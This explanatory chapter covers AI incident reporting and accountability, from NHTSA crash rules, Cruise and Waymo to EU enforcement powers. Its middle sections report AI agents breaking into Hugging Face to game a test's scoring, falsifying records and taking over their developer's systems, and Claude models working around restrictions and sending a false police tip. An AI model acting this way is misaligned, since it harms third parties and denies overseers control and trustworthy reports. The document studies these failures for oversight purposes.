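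Incident reports can reveal faults that are too rare for pre-release tests to catch. Suppose a fault affects one task in 200,000. A trial of 10,000 tasks would probably miss it, but if ten companies each use the system for a million tasks a year, the fault will occur about 50 times a year, or about five times at each company. Each company might dismiss its five cases as unrelated, but somebody who reads all 50 reports can see what they have in common. Real use also involves people whom software tests may leave out, such as the remote staff who advise driverless cars.

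### The American crash-reporting order

Self-driving cars have some of the most detailed reporting rules for any AI system. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can sell a new model without prior government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects afterwards and can order a recall. For a driverless car, a recall usually means a software update rather than a trip to a garage.

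Until 2021, NHTSA had little timely information about crashes involving automated vehicles, and that information varied between manufacturers. That year it ordered named companies to report these crashes, as its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions, and "Level 2" assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

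The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and sets these deadlines:

- Companies have five days to report a crash in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they must also report any crash after which a vehicle needs towing.
- Companies have until the 15th of the next month to report less serious crashes of automated driving systems that damage property. They can leave out damage of $1,000 or less if another vehicle ran into theirs.
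- If a company learns something materially new about a serious crash, it must update its report by the 15th of the next month.

A company cannot postpone its report by investigating first, because the five days start when it hears of the crash from any source, including a newspaper or a lawsuit. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo taxi hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. The agency opened an investigation.

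Earlier versions of the order were stricter. The law firm Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) describes one that required a first report within one day and an update after ten days. The 2025 version also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious result is a towed vehicle. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objected that NHTSA should be collecting more data.

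In May 2026, NHTSA defended the changes in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*. It said that reports of minor collisions had rarely helped its investigations and that dropping some categories of paperwork had saved companies 5,639 hours a year. It estimated that the remaining work takes 19,208 hours a year, which is roughly ten full-time jobs across the industry. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

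The published reports are hard to compare. Companies do not have to state how many vehicles they run or how many miles those vehicles drive, so the company with the most crashes may have the fewest per mile. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the description of the crash, the software version and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. A maker of Level 2 cars may never hear of a crash unless the owner complains.

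The order also defines a crash as a physical impact, so it does not require a report when a car repeatedly does something dangerous without hitting anything. NHTSA declined to add near misses because this would increase the burden on companies, and said it also uses complaints and news reports to decide what to investigate. Manufacturers must still report a safety defect once they recognise one.

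### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

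Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. By the time its staff met regulators the next day, more than 100 employees knew about it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct. At the meetings, staff did not mention the dragging. They relied on a video to show it, but a poor internet connection may have prevented some officials from seeing it.

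The omission concealed the most important fact for a safety regulator, which was that the taxi had driven on with the pedestrian underneath. A human driver had caused the first impact, and even a good driver in the taxi's position might have hit her. But driving on was a software fault, and other Cruise cars had the same software. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to correct the fault.

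California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. The state's utilities commission later fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars every quarter. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

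Quinn Emanuel had blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that anyone meant to deceive the regulators. Prosecutors, who could compel evidence and bring charges, obtained an admission that went further than the firm's findings.

### The school buses in Austin

Cruise had reported the crash, so regulators at least knew there was something to investigate. The next major problem with driverless taxis became known through a school district's cameras and local news footage.

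Drivers in Texas must stop and remain stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights. Buses in the Austin Independent School District carry cameras that film vehicles passing while the bus's stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, the footage showed Waymo's cars doing this. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) records that NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October, but only because of media reports about one car in Atlanta.

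On 20 November, the Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The district's letter listed 19 violations. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that five happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one case, a Waymo car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

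The letter gave NHTSA much better evidence than a single video. Tanya Topka, who leads the agency's defects office, cited the 19 incidents in an email asking Waymo whether it had paused its service, fixed the software or planned a recall. Waymo did not pause its service, but it filed a recall on 10 December. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo admitted that cars stopped or stopping for a bus had sometimes set off again before the bus switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

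The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo said it had updated them all by 17 November, before filing the recall. The filing therefore did not change the vehicles, but it put Waymo's description of the defect and the date of the repair on record so that NHTSA could check whether the repair had worked.

The violations continued. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had counted 20 by 11 December and 23 by 23 January 2026. That day, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, opened its own investigation.

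The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident on 12 January that did not fit the defect in the recall. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The same dangerous behaviour can therefore have more than one cause, and updating the car's software would not by itself correct a remote assistant's mistake.

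The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates this finding. The board has described the wrong answer but has not determined the probable cause. It may still ask, for example, what the assistant could see on the screen, or why the software let one answer override the flashing lights. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

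On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a "recall query", which examines whether a repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the update. NHTSA has not published the total, but the district's letter implies that Austin alone had recorded 14 violations by 5 November 2025. If the agency counted all of those, at least 15 incidents must have come after the update.

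Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but the agency's investigation ran for almost a year after the fix and only about a month before it, so the count does not mean that the cars got worse. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

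Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo also maintains its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision. Human drivers often break this law. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers, and the district records thousands of such violations a year. A fair comparison would require knowing how often Waymo cars and human drivers encounter a stopped bus, and neither the company nor the district has published this.

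Because none of these violations involved a collision, the crash order did not require Waymo to report them. A rule that also covered serious traffic violations would have required the company to report them to NHTSA, including any in districts whose buses have no cameras.

### The investigation at OpenAI

Companies that test AI agents can also learn of a failure from outsiders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, six days after the height of the attack. OpenAI found that its agents were responsible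 on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI investigated the incident itself and also invited outsiders to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the outside findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. They took no payment from OpenAI beyond about $400,000 in free credits.

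The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices from the evening of 29 July. They began with about 285 transcripts, each recording what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could miss agents that had contributed in other ways. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, in early and mid-August. On the third visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search.

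They spent six days on site and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so to check whether the company had given them everything relevant, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their collection included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the messages. Many transcripts lacked small parts, and about 7 per cent contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

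If OpenAI had detected the incident earlier, it could also have secured a more reliable copy of the messages. It copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control over the system that stored them to alter or delete some. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the record, but could not rule it out.

The investigation found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how a test was scored so that they could trick the scoring. They had already found a way to produce the answers, contrary to the common account that they broke in to steal them. The investigation also identified impossible tasks as a contributing cause, which other developers can act on. The test's creators estimate that between 30 and 40 per cent of its programs could not be broken into in the prescribed way, and an impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for ways to cheat.

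OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or concealed their actions, and whether the test had contributed. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. The investigators had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

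About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident. The investigators therefore could not run the model to repeat the behaviour under different conditions. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

Three people could not read the transcripts in six days either, since many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5 per cent of the agents, so they lacked what Ghanem and Al-Bander call substrate independence. The model missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

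OpenAI had the right to redact the report, but not a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

The investigators admitted in a footnote that they had worried a critical report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

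### Critics and defenders

Several readers harshly criticized *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* in comments on the version posted to the forum LessWrong. One called the team much too small and the scope much too narrow, and asked why nobody was investigating the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Another said it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite METR next time. The second reader praised the investigators' work but wanted companies to grant the kind of access the NTSB has, or legislators to require it.

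The reliance on AI also drew criticism. Greenblatt himself called the effort a "slop-vestigation", according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time".

The investigators replied to part of this in the report. They said that they could not have examined so much material in the time without AI, and that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming during a very busy period. They also pointed out that OpenAI had twice provided more data when asked. They thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. When a reader on the forum asked what had set off the behaviour, one of the investigators replied that root causes were out of scope.

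The random check of messages and the corrected account of the motive are real results, and they are more convincing than they would have been in OpenAI's own report. But accurate answers to seven questions do not make up for the questions that OpenAI excluded. The most important of these for the public are whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner and whether its repairs will work, and the public has only OpenAI's word on both.

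### METR's own standard

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a description of what a proper investigation should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least to review them in depth.

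Such an investigation would establish what the agents did and how far they might have gone in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the root cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would remove it. They would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. The most thorough investigation would include retraining a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but said a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner.

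By this standard, the work at OpenAI was a narrow first investigation. It answered most of the questions about behaviour but did not cover root causes, remedies, the wider pattern of similar incidents or the agents' willingness to do worse. Nobody has announced an independent second stage.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers knowingly acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping a test environment or faking results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for the report. According to METR, the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

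METR grades each incident on two scales, which its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness is what it did to avoid detection. Neither scale depends on how much damage the agent caused, so a near miss can rank as serious, which it cannot under NHTSA's crash order. The count of 44 incidents does not show how common such behaviour is, because it depends on what developers noticed and shared.

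### How aviation investigates

The critics who wanted "NTSB-level access" were referring to a system in which investigators can act without being invited. An American airline must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its records until the board takes them over. The board can enter the site, inspect anything relevant and subpoena documents and testimony.

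| | METR's standard | The investigation at OpenAI | An NTSB air accident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The developer, ideally with independent researchers in charge | OpenAI, by invitation | The NTSB, under its own legal authority |
| What it covers | Behaviour, root causes and planned remedies | Seven agreed questions about behaviour | Anything that may have contributed to the accident |
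| Access | The models, transcripts, staff and training data | Transcripts, messages and nine researchers, but not the main model | Wreckage, recorders, records and witnesses, by subpoena if necessary |
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Often one to two years |

The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates, but it controls their role more tightly. It makes airlines and manufacturers "parties" to an investigation because they know the aircraft best. They supply engineers and may propose conclusions, but the board writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. In the school bus investigation, Waymo and the Austin school district are both parties, so the district, which supplied the evidence, has the same formal standing as the company.

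The board cannot fine anyone or order a repair, but it publishes its recommendations, and companies usually adopt them. The law keeps the board's findings on probable cause out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies and crews to cooperate.

Aviation has a separate answer to the worry in METR's footnote that openness will discourage reporting. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and mechanics can report near misses. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not punish them for it. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI scheme could similarly protect people who report honestly, and could penalise concealment as prosecutors did with Cruise. Staff at AI companies have less reassurance, especially since OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact in October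 in a dispute over how he had handled information.

Unlike a plane crash, which is obvious and leaves wreckage where it fell, an AI failure may go unnoticed, its logs may expire, and the developer may change the model within days. A two-year investigation may end after several newer models have replaced the one it examined. Some accidents have clear physical causes, but nobody yet has a reliable method for tracing an agent's decision back to its training. A public AI investigator would therefore need to secure evidence quickly and publish interim findings, as the NTSB did two months after the January incident in Austin.

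### Actions on real websites and the deadlines for reporting them

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a different set of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

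In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A false tip can waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and the police could not know that a machine had written this one until Anthropic told them.

Anthropic published this account itself, which Cruise did not do with the dragging, but few legal duties would have forced the company to publish it. California requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its emergency services office, and the European Union has reporting rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for high-risk uses. For those general-purpose models, EU law requires reporting without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and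 Anthropic have signed sets specific deadlines.

| Rule | Deadline | The break-in at Hugging Face | The false police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, frontier developers | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Arguable | Almost certainly not covered |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Probably covered, if the rules apply to models still in testing | Probably not covered |
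| EU, high-risk uses | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Not covered | Not covered |

California's narrow definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights, and harm from a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July break-in caused no reported injuries, so only the part on deception could apply. OpenAI could argue that the agents meant to deceive an automated scoring program rather than the company. Wijk and colleagues found that intent in the agents' reasoning they read.

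In Europe, the main uncertainty is whether the law covers research on an unreleased model. The European Commission may have to settle this in the investigations it reportedly plans to open. Even if the law applies, the false tip would probably not have to be reported, because it did no serious harm to anyone's health, rights or property.

Illinois will also require large frontier developers to report serious incidents, but its law takes effect in January 2027, after both events. New York's similar law takes effect the same month and sets a 72-hour deadline. Both laws mainly target catastrophic risk, so a report about a false police tip would be unlikely in either state.

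Most of these deadlines also start only when the company discovers the incident. If Anthropic had found the false tip two months after Claude sent it and reported it the next day, it would still have met them. A short deadline does little good without a duty to monitor what agents do on other people's systems, and it may give a company a reason not to look. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but a website's owner can do so only if it can tell that an AI agent was responsible, and the Philadelphia police had no way of knowing.

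## How findings lead to correction: appeals, sanctions and liability

When an outsider proves that a system is faulty, usually only its operator or developer can fix it. They may prefer to lose an occasional case and leave the system as it is, as Australia's government did when tribunals cancelled individual Robodebt debts.

Publicity alone is sometimes enough to make companies correct their systems. In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test showing that three companies' software for guessing people's gender from photographs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test six months later. The error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped from 34.5 to 4.1 per cent at Megvii, from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft and from 34.7 to 17 per cent at IBM. Amazon and Kairos,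 which the first test had left out, had error rates of 31 and 22.5 per cent for the same group.

No law forced the three companies to act, and they might have improved their software anyway. Their customers could compare products, and a more accurate one was easier to sell. A benefits agency has no customers to lose, and correcting its software may cost it money, so someone has to be able to compel it to respond. The ways of doing this differ considerably.

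| Route | Who can start it | What they need | How long it takes | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The affected person | Evidence that their own decision was wrong | Weeks or months | Usually one decision |
| Lawsuit | Injured people, and in some countries associations | A breach of the law and, for damages, a loss | Often years | One decision, or the rule behind all of them |
| Regulator's action | The regulator, often after a complaint | A breach of a rule it enforces | Days for an urgent order, years for some fines | The whole system |
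| Insurance or purchasing | An insurer or customer | Enough doubt to refuse or charge more | Until the next contract | Whatever the contract covers |

### Appeals and the European right to a human decision

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the European Union have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. An operator may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An operator that relies on a contract or consent must let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

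In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed a large gap in this rule. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and treated the rest as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision, but the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

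A company that sells scores therefore has to know how its customers use them. If lenders reject almost everyone below a certain score, the company must qualify for one of the three exceptions and offer the safeguards. The Court set no percentage for "strongly", so a judge can look at what happens in practice, and a lender cannot avoid the rule just by adjusting a formula, as an employer can under New York's hiring law.

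The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a list of every step in the calculation would be enough, because she could not use either to check the result. The Court suggested that Dun & Bradstreet could instead tell her how different data would have changed the outcome.

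Such an answer would have helped the freelance translator whose income the bank's software misread. If the bank had told her that she would have passed with a monthly income of 2,600 euros instead of 1,400, she would have seen the mistake at once. To give that answer, the bank and its suppliers would have needed to keep the income estimate. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The Court did not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

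The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rule when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone if they inform people and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. More of the protection in the UK now depends on what the affected person does after a decision, whereas an operator in the EU must establish that an exception applies before automating one.

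Many people don't appeal automated decisions. Some never learn that software was involved, and few will spend days arguing over a phone contract worth 10 euros a month. Those who do appeal are likely to be better informed or better advised, so their cases may not include the system's worst faults. A person who wins normally gets a new decision, but the operator doesn't have to check whether it made the same mistake with anyone else.

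### Michigan's fraud software

Unemployed people in Michigan had a right to appeal, but many learned of the accusation against them only after the deadline. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). MiDAS searched current and old claims for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It also averaged a person's earnings over a quarter of the year, much as Robodebt did.

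When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the person a short questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. If the person did not reply within ten days, the software found them guilty of fraud. The agency put many of these questionnaires in online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended.

The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment and interest, so someone MiDAS accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 owed at least $10,000. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds without going to court, and some people went bankrupt. People had 30 days to appeal, but some first learned of the accusation when their tax refund did not arrive.

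The state later reviewed the cases, starting with 22,427 that the software had decided alone, and found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings in that group were wrong. By 2017 it had checked all 40,195 such cases from the system's first 22 months and reversed 85 per cent. It also reversed 44 per cent of another 22,589 cases in which a person had been involved. In total, about 44,000 accusations, or 70 per cent, were false. Human involvement may have reduced errors, though the two sets of cases probably differed in other ways, and an error rate of 44 per cent is still very high.

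An examiner could have found this without the source code, because about 17 cases in a random sample of 20 fully automated ones would have been wrong. The design was also obviously flawed, since fraud requires intent and a mismatch between two records cannot show that anyone lied.

In April 2015, claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August. Under a settlement in early 2017, it agreed to complete the review and stop collecting the disputed money, and it refunded about $21 million.

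Compensation for the harm took much longer. A second group had sued in a state court in September 2015. Michigan argued that the group had waited too long, and an appeals court agreed. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court revived the case, ruling that the time limit ran from the day the state took a person's money. In July 2022 the court ruled that people could claim damages for a breach of their right to fair treatment under Michigan's constitution. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million, nine years after it had switched MiDAS on.

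The lawsuits therefore helped to stop the system within months but took seven years to produce damages. They also depended on lawyers and a union willing to take the case. Some countries let associations sue without waiting for injured people to come forward. In the Netherlands, a coalition of civil rights groups and a trade union federation challenged SyRI, a government system that searched for possible welfare fraud. In 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI because the government kept the model secret and so no one could verify it. The groups did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone.

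### Orders, recalls and fines

A regulator can also act against a whole system without a claim from someone who was harmed. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid's software had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and staff had followed or searched some of them. The company also had to delete the images and any models built with them, so that it could not keep benefiting from its misconduct. But Rite Aid had stopped using the software in 2020, more than three years before the order.

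A recall requires the developer to repair a system, but someone still has to check the repair, as Waymo's school bus violations showed. Fines work only if they are large and likely enough to outweigh what the company gains by breaking the rules. Cruise lost far more from the suspension of its permits than from its fines, and New York's daily penalties for failing to have hiring tools audited had little effect while the city hardly looked for violations.

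The best evidence that inspections with penalties work comes from outside AI. California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) found that injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and injury costs by 26 per cent at the inspected firms, compared with similar firms the regulator had not picked. Nobody has yet run a comparable trial with AI systems.

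### The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the broadest new powers. Its AI Office has enforced the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The office can first demand documents and information, then test the model, either itself or through independent experts, and finally request changes (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under Article 93 of the Act, those changes can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

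A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Article 101 sets the same maximum for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. The Commission must first show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently and give it a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Christoph puts 3 per cent of turnover at more than 9 billion euros for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

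Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), examiners may get access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the examiners tested, so the developer cannot use them to prepare its model for the same questions. When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

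The regulation also allows interim measures. If the Commission finds signs of a breach and an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The legal texts provide for this, although the technology lawyer Barry Scannell told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the AI Office cannot restrict models in this way. Scannell also objected that a restriction may achieve little if the model remains available on the internet, which is harder to answer.

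A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and the Commission may then investigate. An alert needs the support of a majority of members, but only a third are needed to ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, as *California is deciding who may verify AI* explains. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the European Commission.

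Some of the panel's members know the subject well. Hjalmar Wijk of METR co-wrote the outside report on the Hugging Face break-in, and the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, criticised how much that investigation relied on AI. But METR has staff inside Anthropic, so the Commission would have to weigh that relationship before appointing anyone from METR to test a model.

The office is also small. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Outsiders can supply some of the missing information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers and another for companies that build products on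 someone else's model. The public complaint form covers AI systems that the office supervises, but not the models inside them.

### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The Commission's first big test concerns the break-ins of summer 2026. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Reuters reported on 31 July that the Commission was talking to both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

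On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and most of them ran on an unreleased model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

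One reply is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents acted on other organisations' real servers. But this stretches the Act's definition of such testing. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended the agents to break into Hugging Face.

Another argument is that a company can put a model into service without selling it. Apollo Research reads the exemption as covering only what happens before a company deploys a model, even internally. On this reading, the Act applies to a model that staff already use for ordinary work. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal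 certainty".

People familiar with the plans gave Bloomberg a third argument, that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This depends on how far a developer's duties for its released models extend to its research on the next ones. If they don't extend that far, the law doesn't cover the most capable models at the stage when people know least about them, but if they do, the Commission could end up supervising ordinary experiments. A test that stays contained is plainly closer to what the exemption was meant to protect than one that damages a stranger's computers, but the text does not distinguish between them. Lagodinsky thinks the Act would need changing if the exemption covers escaped models.

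Enforcement can also have political consequences. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July. According to the same article, the EU had asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months, and the company agreed in June, shortly before it could have been compelled to. The approaching deadline may have influenced Anthropic, but the timing does not prove it.

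Since the Commission has not yet completed a case under these powers, nobody knows whether they will change how developers behave. Its record under the Digital Services Act suggests that fines will come slowly. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of 120 million euros, two years later.

### When the operator is the government

When a government agency relies on AI, the judges who review its decisions may be unable to tell whether the software works. US federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of which they classed as high-impact. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes "deference to audit", under which courts would trust the technical side of a decision only if the agency has had its system properly audited.

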